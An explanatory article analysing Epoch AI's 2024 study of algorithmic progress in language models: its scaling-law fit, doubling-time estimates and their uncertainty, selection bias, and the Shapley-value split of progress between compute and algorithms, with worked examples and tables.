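# Epoch AI's attribution of language-model progress to compute and algorithms

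## What did the study try to measure, and how?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) tried to work out how much of the improvement in language models, which are computer programs that predict text, came from larger training runs and how much from better methods between 2012 and 2023. The best models of 2012 struggled to form coherent sentences, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. By early 2024, hundreds of millions of people were using models such as GPT-4. Over those years, developers used vastly more computation for training and also found better ways to train. The paper's nine authors came from Epoch AI, the FutureTech group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Northeastern University. They released a preprint in March 2024 and presented a revised version, with somewhat different numbers, at the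 NeurIPS machine-learning conference that year.

Forecasters care about the split between compute and algorithms because growth in computing power may slow, and the effect on AI progress depends on how much of that progress came from more computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assumed that research on better methods also requires computing power. They projected that, under OpenAI's own spending forecasts, AI agents would complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the simple trend continued.

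### Loss, parameters and compute

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of making a language model. Developers split a large body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The model stores what it learns in its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data.

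Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It is well approximated by 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations to make the model's prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust that parameter. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

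The loss is the average error of the model's predictions, measured as cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. Papers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 3 is a perplexity of about 20, equivalent to guessing among 20 equally likely tokens every time.

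The measure is still in use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using it to compare developers and released some of OpenAI's own figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss on a fixed set of its own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Epoch's data stop in 2023, so its estimated rate of progress is a poor guide to the pace today.

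Better methods include better network designs, or architectures. For much of the 2010s, the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, lets each token draw directly on all the earlier tokens in the context window. The switch from LSTMs to transformers is a clear example of what Ho and colleagues call algorithmic progress, a change that lets developers reach the same performance with fewer resources. They studied only pre-training, so they excluded techniques that improve a model afterwards, such as fine-tuning or prompting it to reason in steps.

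### The data

Ho and colleagues gathered other researchers' published results for around 410 models from 226 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves, rather than training models to compare side by side. The fit requires each model's perplexity on a standard text, publication date, number of parameters and training dataset size. The analysis included about 231 models.

All the perplexities come from three benchmarks. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles and share the same test text, though WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. Penn Treebank is an older collection, mostly of newspaper text. Ho and colleagues chose these because researchers had reported scores on them for many years, so an LSTM from 2014 can be compared with a transformer from 2022.

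They left out several kinds of model that they expected to scale differently from the rest:

- models that retrieve stored text while predicting, or that use a cache
- models that learned from the outputs of another model (distillation)
- models that someone had compressed or pruned after training
- models whose design came from an automated architecture search

They also kept at most three models per paper in the main fit, so that a paper with a dozen near-identical models wouldn't count a dozen times. They report in the main text that this removed about 50 more models, but in an appendix they put the number at about 35.

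The dataset contains 103 transformers and 127 models of other kinds, most of them recurrent networks. Around 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while the largest training runs at the time of the study used about 10^25. Most of the evidence therefore comes from research models trained with at least a thousand times less compute than the systems people usually have in mind when they cite the result.

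### Adding time to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from N and D. Ho and colleagues started from the one that DeepMind researchers published with Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for a perfect model because the next word is not always predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from having too little data. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the original fitted values as A ≈ 406.4, B ≈ 410.7, α ≈ 0.34 and β ≈ 0.28. With these values, Chinchilla's parameter term is about 0.08 and its data term is about 0.16. Doubling the parameters would shrink the parameter term by 21%, but no increase in parameters would reduce the data term.

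This formula has no place for better methods. It describes one kind of transformer at one moment. Ho and colleagues brought time in by supposing that progress makes each parameter and each token worth more every year. With Y for the publication date and Y₀ for a reference year, they defined effective parameters and effective data:

N_eff = N × exp[g_N (Y − Y₀)]

D_eff = D × exp[g_D (Y − Y₀)]

If g_D were 0.69, a billion tokens would do the work of two billion a year later and four billion the year after. Putting N_eff and D_eff into the scaling law in place of N and D gives

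L = E + (A/N^α_param) × exp[−α_year (Y − Y₀)] + (B/D^β_data) × exp[−β_year (Y − Y₀)]

The exponents α_param and β_data correspond to the old α and β. The new coefficients, α_year and β_year, are the yearly rates at which the two terms shrink when N and D stay the same. The growth rates are g_N = α_year/α_param and g_D = β_year/β_data.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 variants of this equation by how well each predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. In their preferred variant, number 7 in the paper, A and B have separate values for each benchmark because some texts are harder to predict than others, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all three benchmarks. They set E, the irreducible loss, to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it and including it barely changed the estimated speed of progress. That leaves ten numbers to fit, and the equation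 accounts for about 91% of the variation in held-out data.

The preferred equation represents algorithmic progress only through a model's date. It has no variable for the architecture, the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the parameters) or any other method. If a 2021 model has a lower loss than a 2017 model with the same N and D, the difference is included in the yearly coefficients, whatever caused it. These coefficients therefore combine the effects of the transformer, better optimisers and well-chosen training settings.

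The study also counts better data as algorithmic progress. Its equation cannot separate better text from better use of text, and Ho and colleagues state in the preprint that the measured savings cover both. For this reason, Ho wrote two years later in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that "algorithmic progress" was probably "a bit of a misnomer". To show the effect of data, the preprint cites an experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter copy of GPT-3, in which adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. By their estimate, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so this change in data is worth between three and four years of it. The example is extreme because WikiText is itself made of Wikipedia articles, and they expect only a small number of models in the dataset to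 show the effect.

The yearly coefficients also include the effect of increases in context length, the amount of preceding text a model can use for each prediction. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that these increases had 10 to 60% as much effect on loss per year as algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues define D as the size of the dataset, so a model trained on its text a hundred times has the same D as one trained on it once. The extra passes use compute. If the number of passes changed over the years, its effect on loss would look like a change in algorithms.

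Every model published on the same day gets the same yearly multiplier, which assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods and data at any given time. In a later article for Epoch AI, Ho calls that assumption "clearly false".

### From coefficients to a doubling time

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress in a single number. Since C ≈ 6ND, effective compute is 6 × N_eff × D_eff, or physical compute multiplied by exp[(g_N + g_D)(Y − Y₀)]. A training run with an efficiency gain of 4 reaches the loss that would have taken four times as much compute with the reference year's methods.

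The doubling time follows in a few lines. Effective data have doubled when exp[g_D × T_D] = 2. Taking logarithms gives T_D = ln 2/g_D, and since g_D = β_year/β_data,

T_D = (β_data/β_year) ln 2

The same steps for parameters give

T_N = (α_param/α_year) ln 2

Growth rates add when quantities multiply, and a growth rate is ln 2 divided by a doubling time, so for effective compute

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

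The conference version reports β_data = 0.030, β_year = 0.038, α_param = 0.083 and α_year = −0.001. Working these through:

| | Exponent | Yearly coefficient | Multiplier per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective parameters | 0.083 | −0.001 | 0.99 | none (halves in about 58 years) |
| Effective data | 0.030 | 0.038 | 3.55 | 6.6 months |
| Effective compute | – | – | 3.51 | 6.6 months |

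Ho and colleagues report a median of 6.1 months. Rounding in the published coefficients is too small to explain why this differs from the figure calculated from those coefficients. Their figure is the median over many refits on resampled data, and the median of a ratio need not match the ratio of two separately reported coefficients. The better-known figure of "approximately every 8 months" comes from pooling estimates from the preferred equation and other specifications.

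It would be a mistake to take the table literally and conclude that eleven years of research led models to use data much more efficiently but parameters no more efficiently.

Across the refits, when one of the two yearly coefficients is higher, the other is lower. The refits therefore give some information about the coefficients' combined effect, but little about how it divides between parameters and training data.

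The large multiplier also comes from small effects. At a fixed dataset size, one year shrinks the data term by 3.7%, while doubling the dataset shrinks it by only 2.1%. A year is therefore equivalent to 1.83 doublings of data, or a factor of 3.55. If the data exponent were Chinchilla's 0.28 and the yearly coefficient stayed at 0.038, the doubling time would be about five years. This shows how strongly the result depends on the exponent, though it isn't an alternative estimate, because a refit would change both coefficients. Ho and colleagues suspect that their exponents are low because of the range of compute in their data, where Chinchilla's scaling law and an earlier one with a much smaller exponent have similar slopes.

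The formula for T_C also treats a doubling of effective data alone as equal to a doubling of compute, although a developer with twice the compute would normally spend some of it on a larger model. To check the effect of this simplification, Ho and colleagues computed numerically how far the loss falls when compute doubles and N and D take their best values, then solved for the time that algorithmic progress needs to produce the same fall. The median time was again 6.1 months.

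## How firm is the estimate that compute needs halve every eight months?

Both versions of the study give a halving time of about eight months, but from different calculations. The preprint's preferred equation gives 8.4 months, while pooling 13 equations in the conference version gives a median of 7.5 months.

| Doubling time in months | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
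| Preferred equation, 90% interval | not given | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Preferred equation, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Pooled equations, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled equations, 90% interval | not given | 1.7 to 22.5 |
| Pooled equations, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

In the main text of the conference version, Ho and colleagues call the range of 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95% interval, but in their abstract they call it a 90% interval. The 90% label is consistent with one of their footnotes, which gives a wider range for the 95% interval.

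These intervals look narrower in months than they do as annual growth rates. Effective compute grows 2.8-fold a year with a doubling time of eight months, 1.5-fold with 22 months and 64-fold with two months. The lowest figure in the table, 0.9 months, would mean a gain of about 10,000-fold a year. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast estimates and include them for transparency.

Epoch AI calculated the intervals by bootstrapping. It drew models at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, refitted the equation to the new sample, and did this 100 times. A 95% interval from 100 refits leaves out only two or three estimates at each end, so a few unusual samples can move its limits a long way.

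Ho and colleagues made two changes between the preprint and the conference version. They rechecked the data and corrected errors, and they note that the new results fall well within the old intervals. They also changed how they pooled the equations. The preprint pooled the ten specifications that predicted best, but a specification was an equation plus a setting, so one equation could count several times. By the preprint's error figures, the best ten came from only five equations. The conference version uses each equation once, at its best setting, so it reflects more of the disagreement between equations.

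The web summary by Ho and colleagues still gives the preprint's range of 5 to 14 months, but the conference abstract's range of 2 to 22 months is better to quote.

### How the study compared 90 specifications

The 90 or so specifications are 15 equations, each fitted at six strengths of a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Some equations give each benchmark its own constants, exponents or yearly rates. Some allow progress only in the use of parameters, or only in the use of data. Three, numbered 13 to 15, let the scaling exponents differ between architectures or change over time.

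Ho and colleagues compared the specifications by leave-one-out cross-validation. They set one language model aside, fitted the equation to all the others, predicted the loss of the omitted model and squared the error. They repeated this for every model and averaged the squared errors. This guards against overfitting, because an equation with many adjustable numbers can match the noise in the data it was fitted to, but matching that noise doesn't improve its prediction for a model left out of the fit.

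The table gives the lowest average error for eight of the equations, including three that the study used only for comparison.

| Equation | Assumption | Preprint | Conference version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each benchmark has its own yearly rates | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| 13 | Transformers have their own exponents | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| 15 | Steady progress, and exponents that change over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
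| 7 | The preferred equation | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| 14 | Progress only through changing exponents | 0.0630 | 0.0514 |
| 18 | Date and total compute only | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |
| 17 | No progress, transformers have their own exponents | 0.0641 | 0.0567 |
| 16 | No progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |

The preferred equation typically misses a model's loss by about 0.22 (the square root of 0.0468), or its perplexity by about 24%. That error is more than twice the estimated effect of a year of algorithmic progress. Averaging over 231 models still makes a trend detectable, but each model alone provides little evidence of it.

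The two equations with no progress term predict worse than the preferred one, with typical errors of 0.24 and 0.25. This is reasonable evidence that newer models did better than older ones of the same size, but much weaker evidence about how fast models improved, because adding the date improves the predictions only modestly.

Ho and colleagues write that the preferred equation outperforms equations 13 to 15 in cross-validation. That was true in the preprint, though only narrowly for equation 15. In the conference version, equations 13 and 15 have lower errors than the preferred one, which ranks eleventh of the 15 candidates. The sentence appears to be left over from the preprint.

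The differences are small. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that equation 10 predicts best, but they chose equation 7 for sensible reasons. It has fewer coefficients and gives one rate of progress instead of one per benchmark.

The ranking matters more for whether scaling exponents changed. If transformers have larger exponents than LSTMs, their advantage grows with scale, and no single doubling time describes progress at every scale. Ho and colleagues argue that changing exponents played little part. When they fitted equation 15, which allows both changing exponents and steady yearly rates of progress, the steady rates accounted for nearly all of the progress. Equation 14, which allows only changing exponents, did about as badly at five of its six penalty settings as the equations that allow no progress. These results are evidence against a gradual drift in the exponents, but not against a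 difference between transformers and older architectures. Equation 13, which allows for such a difference, predicts slightly better than the preferred equation. Later experiments tested this difference directly.

### Doubling times under other choices

Ho and colleagues also changed the preferred equation, or its data, in several ways. The intervals below are 90%, except in the four rows on tokens seen, where they are 95%.

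| Change | Conference median (months) | Conference interval | Preprint median (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Add an irreducible loss | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Add a term for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 | 8.0 |
| Allow correlated errors within a paper | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 | 8.1 |
| Keep only models trained on the benchmark's training text but not its test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 | not given |
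| Count tokens seen | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 | 3.5 |
| Count tokens seen, assume one pass where unknown | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 | 9.1 |
| Count tokens seen, with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 | 5.7 |
| Same, assume one pass where unknown | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Use total compute only | 1 to 5 | rejected | 1 to 5 |

The first four changes move the median by less than two months, but two of them are weak tests. When Ho and colleagues added an irreducible loss, its fitted value was zero for WikiText-103 and slightly below zero for WikiText-2. A value of zero leaves the equation unchanged, and real text can't have a negative irreducible loss. The vocabulary test is weak because most models evaluated on a given benchmark have vocabularies of similar size.

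The fourth test checks whether contamination affects the estimate. About 85% of the models had trained on a benchmark's training text but not its test text, and about 2% had trained on neither. The remaining 13% or so had also trained on the test text, which could make them look better than they were. Leaving these models out barely changed the estimate.

The definition of training data makes a bigger difference. The main analysis uses the size of the dataset and ignores the number of passes over it. An alternative is to count tokens seen, which multiplies the two. Ho and colleagues distrust this definition, with good reason, because some papers report between 100 and 1,000 passes and the benefit of repetition drops sharply after about four. They also lacked the number of passes for around 100 models, so they had to drop those models or assume a single pass.

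With the single-pass assumption and no diminishing returns, the interval includes negative doubling times, which would mean that newer models were less efficient than older ones. Because the doubling time grows without limit as progress slows to nothing, an interval with both signs allows anything from very fast progress to decline. In the preprint, the same test gave 9.1 months, with an interval of 4.8 to 16.9. Such a large change after a round of data corrections suggests that the result isn't robust.

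The equation in the last row does not distinguish between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues reject it because it treats a one-parameter model trained on 10^24 tokens as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters trained on 10^12 tokens. They also write that it predicts far worse than any other equation they considered. Its error was enormous in the preprint, but in the conference version it predicts better than both equations with no progress. The first objection still holds and is enough to reject the equation.

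All of these medians are shorter than the preferred equation's 6.1 months, but a more direct method gave longer halving times. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues looked for later models that matched the performance of a chosen earlier one and compared their training compute. The halving time was 11.7 months for the level of Megatron-LM, a large transformer that Nvidia released in 2019, and 16.6 months for the level of ALiBi, a transformer design from 2021. Both are outside the preferred equation's 90% interval but inside the pooled one. The method doesn't require a scaling law, but its results depend on a handful of models and on the choice of reference. In the preprint, three reference models gave 14.9, 5.9 and 6.9 months.

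Ho and colleagues ran two further tests of whether progress was steady. In one, they let the rate differ before and after the start of a chosen year, and tried each year from 2016 to 2020. Only 2017 showed a pronounced difference, with faster progress afterwards. The transformer was introduced that year and could explain the difference, but the dataset has few models from before 2017, and one of five cutoffs may stand out by chance. Ho and colleagues don't treat the result as strong evidence of a speedup, and they note that the test could easily miss a smaller one.

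The other test fitted the equation to the 127 models that aren't transformers. A clear positive rate would have shown progress beyond the switch to transformers. The test was inconclusive because the 90% interval for the halving time ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months.

### Why date and scale are hard to separate

All of these estimates have to separate the effect of a model's date from the effect of its size, and both rose over the period. Suppose that every developer in a given year used the same amount of data, and that this amount grew at a steady yearly rate k, so that D = D₀ × exp[k(Y − Y₀)]. The data term of the equation then becomes

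(B/D₀^β_data) × exp[−(k × β_data + β_year)(Y − Y₀)]

The data would determine only the sum k × β_data + β_year, not the size of each term. Suppose datasets double every year, so k is 0.69, and the sum is 0.06. A β_data of 0.03 then gives a β_year of 0.039 and a doubling time of 6.4 months, while a β_data of 0.06 gives a β_year of 0.018 and a doubling time of 27 months. Both fit the data equally well, so cross-validation can't distinguish between them.

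The real dataset includes models of many sizes from the same year, and the number of training tokens per parameter varies by more than five orders of magnitude. Comparisons between larger and smaller models of the same date therefore help estimate the exponents. Ho and colleagues still list as one of the study's limitations that scale increased as algorithms improved.

The loss is the sum of a parameter term and a data term, so a faster yearly fall in one can make up for a slower fall in the other. In the middle 90% of 1,000 refits, the yearly rate for parameters, α_year, ranges from −0.032 to 0.017, and the rate for data, β_year, ranges from 0.017 to 0.082. But the sum of the two rates is positive in 94.9% of the refits.

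### Selection bias

Comparing models of the same date works only if the larger ones don't also have systematically better or worse algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that they probably do. Laboratories can test their algorithms in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use, so that decision may depend on how good the algorithms are. The dataset has no measure of algorithm quality other than the model's date.

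To show the effect, Whitfill simplifies the equation to its data term and adds ε, the amount by which a laboratory's methods are better or worse than the trend for that date. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β_data ln D − β_year (Y − Y₀) − β_data ε

The study fits this equation without the last term. If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the fit attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the data. The estimated β_data is then too high and β_year too low, so progress looks slower than it was. If laboratories with better algorithms use less data, progress looks faster. The bias is larger when dataset sizes vary little within a year, because the fit is then based on less independent variation.

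Whitfill is unsure which direction is more likely. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers. But a company with much better algorithms can release the leading model without much data, and has less reason to collect more. Both arguments concern commercial laboratories and apply less well to many of the research models in Epoch's data. When researchers train a model only on a benchmark's own training text, the benchmark determines the dataset size. But they still choose the number of parameters, and the same argument applies to that choice.

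The effect can be large. Whitfill ran simulations with the study's dates and dataset sizes, setting the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between algorithm quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. A true doubling time of about 18 months would therefore look like 50 months in the first case and nine in the second. These results depend on how much algorithm quality is assumed to vary between laboratories, and Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes too seriously. Bootstrapping doesn't capture this kind of error, so the study's intervals leave it out.

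Whitfill also roughly estimates the bias in the study. Selection can't affect the exponent in experiments that vary the scale while holding the algorithms fixed. Whitfill puts the data exponent from such experiments, including a reanalysis of Chinchilla's results, at about 0.37, compared with 0.04 in the preprint. Since the rate of progress is β_year/β_data, an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. With the conference version's exponent of 0.030, the same comparison gives a factor of 12.

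Whitfill calls this "very much a first-pass argument", because the exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the range of compute in their data. The treatment of irreducible loss may also contribute. The experimental exponent describes how loss falls towards a positive minimum, while the preferred equation sets that minimum to zero, so it fits the same flattening curve with a smaller exponent.

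The ninefold figure also conflicts with the simplified equation. Selection changes how the fit divides the sum k × β_data + β_year but not the sum itself, which is 0.04k + 0.036 with the preprint's coefficients. If the true exponent were 0.37, the true β_year would be 0.036 − 0.33k, which is negative unless datasets grew by less than about 12% a year. The two simulation results imply that datasets grew about 2.6-fold a year. A true exponent of 0.37 would then mean that algorithms got worse over the decade, so selection can explain only a small part of the gap.

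Even a small part could matter a lot. With the same growth in datasets, raising the exponent from 0.04 to 0.06 would lengthen the doubling time for effective data from about nine months to about 29 months.

Whitfill suggests two remedies: experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or observational data in which something unrelated to algorithm quality changed how much compute developers used. A public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible is fairly close to the first, because it fixes the dataset, the target loss and the approximate model size. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a 2026 analysis of that contest, estimates the gain since 2019 at about 1.6-fold a year, or a doubling every 18 months. With a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, the estimate rises to about 2.2-fold a year, or a doubling every 10 to 11 months.

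## How did the study divide the credit between compute and algorithms?

A doubling time measures how fast algorithms improved, but their share of the progress also depends on how fast developers scaled up training. Ho and colleagues calculated the share in two ways. For pairs of well-known models, they split the predicted performance gain from one model to the other between compute and algorithms, which gave compute 60 to 95% of the credit. They also compared the growth of physical compute with the growth of efficiency, which gave compute slightly under two-thirds.

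### Why the order of changes matters

In the preferred equation, a larger dataset and newer methods each shrink the data term by some percentage. If each would halve a data term of 1, whichever comes first removes 0.5 and the other removes only 0.25, although the two are equally powerful. Developers made both changes over the same years, so neither order is the correct one.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s. A group of players earns something together, and what each player adds depends on who has already joined. Shapley's rule averages what each player adds over every order in which the players could join. In MathWorld's example, three voters need a majority, so any two or all three earn 1, while a single voter earns nothing. The total rises only when the second voter joins. Each voter comes second in two of the six orders,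 so each gets 1/3.

For n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

φ_i = (1/n!) × Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all n! orders, S is the set of factors that come before i in an order, and v(S) is the improvement when only the factors in S have changed. In the halving example, each change gets the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375.

Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists the axioms behind Shapley's rule. The shares add up to the total, and a player who never changes the result gets nothing. Relabelling the players doesn't change what they get. If two games are added together, each player's shares are added too. No other rule satisfies all of these axioms.

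Erdil and Besiroglu, who both worked on the study, had already used the method on image classifiers. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), they fitted accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, to training compute, dataset size and date. They estimated that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. When they compared pairs of well-known classifiers, they usually attributed 25 to 70% of the improvement to algorithms and 30 to 55% to compute. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* rounds this to 45% for compute, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. Algorithms mattered more in the early years and compute more in the later ones.

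A Shapley value depends on the scale on which v measures improvement. When Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the division with log-odds instead of accuracy, though, no algorithmic share changed by more than 1.4 percentage points.

### A worked example

This example uses the conference version's coefficients for WikiText-103, but the inputs are invented. Suppose that N and D each grow 1,000-fold over nine years from the study's reference values. The example leaves out progress in parameter efficiency, which the study estimates at almost zero.

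The parameter term starts at e^0.903 = 2.467 and the data term at e^0.791 = 2.206, so the loss starts at 4.673. Three things then change:

- growth in N multiplies the parameter term by 1000^−0.083 = 0.564
- growth in D multiplies the data term by 1000^−0.030 = 0.813
- nine years of better methods multiply the data term by e^(−0.038 × 9) = 0.710

The loss falls by 2.009 in total, to 2.664. If efficiency improves before the data grows, it lowers the data term by 0.639. If it improves afterwards, the data term has already fallen to 1.793, and efficiency lowers it by only 0.519. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so efficiency is credited with the average, 0.579. The parameter term is separate, so its contribution is 1.077 in any order.

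Perplexity falls from 107 to 14. Dividing this fall is harder than dividing the fall in loss, because perplexity is e raised to the whole loss, which makes every factor interact with every other.

| Change | Fall in loss if first | Fall in loss if last | Share of loss reduction | Fall in perplexity if first | Fall in perplexity if last | Share of perplexity reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
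| 1,000 times more parameters | 1.077 | 1.077 | 53.6% | 70.5 | 27.8 | 50.5% |
| 1,000 times more data | 0.413 | 0.293 | 17.6% | 36.2 | 4.9 | 19.6% |
| Nine years of data efficiency | 0.639 | 0.519 | 28.8% | 50.5 | 9.8 | 29.9% |

The two sets of shares are close, but the perplexity shares average over much larger differences between orderings. Better methods lower perplexity by 50.5 if they are added first and by 9.8 if they are added last.

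In the preprint, Ho and colleagues write that they divided the reduction in predicted perplexity. In the conference version, they write only that the division is "in linear space". This probably means the same thing, since the loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Dividing the reduction in loss instead would hardly change the algorithmic share in the example.

### The range of 60 to 95%

Ho and colleagues applied the method to 12 pairs drawn from six models: a recurrent network from 2012, an LSTM from 2016, a transformer from 2018, OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3, and DeepMind's Gopher. The table shows eight of the pairs, and its last column gives the preprint's separate figures for parameter efficiency and data efficiency.

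| Pair | Parameter scaling | Data scaling | Data efficiency | Algorithms in the preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 RNN to 2016 LSTM | 16.9% | 40.4% | 43.8% | 40.8% |
| 2012 RNN to 2018 transformer | 48.1% | 20.6% | 32.1% | 32.9% |
| 2012 RNN to GPT-3 | 50.2% | 26.0% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 2012 RNN to Gopher | 54.8% | 24.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% |
| 2016 LSTM to 2018 transformer | 82.6% | 0.0% | 17.9% | 20.8% |
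| 2016 LSTM to GPT-3 | 69.9% | 20.0% | 10.3% | 10.7% |
| 2018 transformer to GPT-2 | 56.8% | 38.2% | 5.0% | 4.9% |
| 2018 transformer to Gopher | 61.9% | 25.4% | 12.9% | 12.8% |

The study's best-known estimate is that 60 to 95% of the gains came from compute and 5 to 40% from algorithms. These ranges run from the lowest pair to the highest and include none of the uncertainty in the coefficients, so they are not confidence intervals. They fit the preprint, where algorithms' share is 4.9 to 40.8%, better than the conference version, where it is 5.0 to 43.8%. Ho and colleagues left the summary sentence unchanged between versions. They say in the caption that the values come from point estimates and are "meant for illustrative purposes only".

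The conference version omits the column for parameter efficiency because its values are "almost always 0%". The other three columns add up to 101.1% for the first pair and to more than 100% for nearly all the rest. Ho and colleagues attribute the excess to rounding, but rounding three figures to one decimal place can add at most 0.15 points. The omitted values are probably slightly negative, because the fitted α_year is slightly negative. Including them would lower the algorithmic share for the first pair to about 42.7%.

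Algorithms get only 17.9% of the credit in the row from the LSTM to the 2018 transformer, even though it spans the switch between architectures. The preferred equation has no variable for architecture, so it would give the same share if the second model were another LSTM with the same date, size and dataset.

Algorithms get only 5.0% of the credit from the transformer to GPT-2 because GPT-2 came out about five months after that transformer, with far more parameters and training data. At a steady yearly rate, five months of algorithmic progress contributes little compared with such an increase in scale. For Gopher, which came out about three years after the same transformer, the share is 12.9%.

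### Why the algorithmic share fell

Algorithms get less credit in the later pairs of models, and Ho and colleagues consider three explanations. Developers may have increased their spending on compute faster than algorithms improved, especially after GPT-2. The transformer may have been a pivotal innovation followed by less important ones, or innovation may have slowed overall. They favour the first explanation because their estimated rate of algorithmic progress rises slightly after the start of 2018, when it should have fallen under the other two.

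A more basic reason to set the other two aside is that the preferred equation uses the same yearly rate of progress throughout, so a slowdown can't appear in shares calculated from it. The falling share reflects faster growth in models and datasets, along with the choice of pairs, and doesn't show whether algorithms improved more slowly.

Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that compute grew by an average of 9% a year between the transformer and GPT-3, compared with 2% between the 2012 network and GPT-2. These can't be ordinary growth rates, because Ho and colleagues elsewhere use a doubling time of six months, which means growth of 300% a year.

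*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar trend with a different method. It models benchmark performance in log-odds as a sum of contributions from scaling, shared algorithmic progress, the company and the individual model. Because the contributions are added together, each one's share is its size divided by the total, regardless of the order in which they are counted. At the frontier, scaling's share rose from 77% to 88% over time.

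### The split in effective compute

The second calculation compares growth factors and ignores loss. A halving time of 7.5 months, the pooled median, means 14.4 halvings in the nine years from 2014 to 2023, or about a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. For physical compute, Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that training budgets doubled about every six months, and they put the growth at around a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. Because the factors multiply, Ho and colleagues compare their logarithms, and conclude that physical compute supplied "slightly under two-thirds" of the increase.

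The figures for growth in physical compute are inconsistent. Doubling every six months for nine years gives 2^18, or about 260,000-fold growth, but the text gives a million-fold and the accompanying chart shows 17 million-fold.

| Growth in physical compute | Where it comes from | Implied doubling time | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 260,000-fold | Six-month doublings for nine years | 6.0 months | 56% |
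| 1 million-fold | The text | 5.4 months | 58% |
| 17 million-fold | The chart | 4.5 months | 62% |

"Slightly under two-thirds" fits the chart better than the text. In the web summary, Ho and colleagues say algorithms contributed "roughly half as much" as compute scaling, but the proportion is 60% even with the chart's figure, and 80% with six-month doublings.

The length of the period drops out of this calculation. If algorithms double effective compute every T_alg months and physical compute doubles every T_phys months, then

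compute's share = T_alg / (T_alg + T_phys)

If the compute needed to reach a given performance halves every 7.5 months and the compute used in training doubles every 6 months, compute gets 56% of the credit. With the preferred equation's median halving time of 6.1 months, its share is 50%. Across the pooled 90% interval for the halving time, 1.7 to 22.5 months, the share ranges from 22% to 79%. So this calculation gives little support to the claim that compute mattered more.

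Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive. They did not observe a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, anywhere in their dataset. They wouldn't expect to, since early researchers were unlikely to train language models with very large amounts of compute. They also warn that some improvements may work only at certain scales, and that their results are not compelling evidence that a tiny model with every modern method could match a very large older one.

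### Why the two splits differ

The two methods give different answers for the worked example, even though both use the same coefficients. Physical compute grows a million-fold, and nine years of gains in data efficiency contribute a factor of about 89,000. In natural logarithms these are 13.8 and 11.4, so algorithms account for 45% of the growth in effective compute, but they account for only 29% of the fall in loss.

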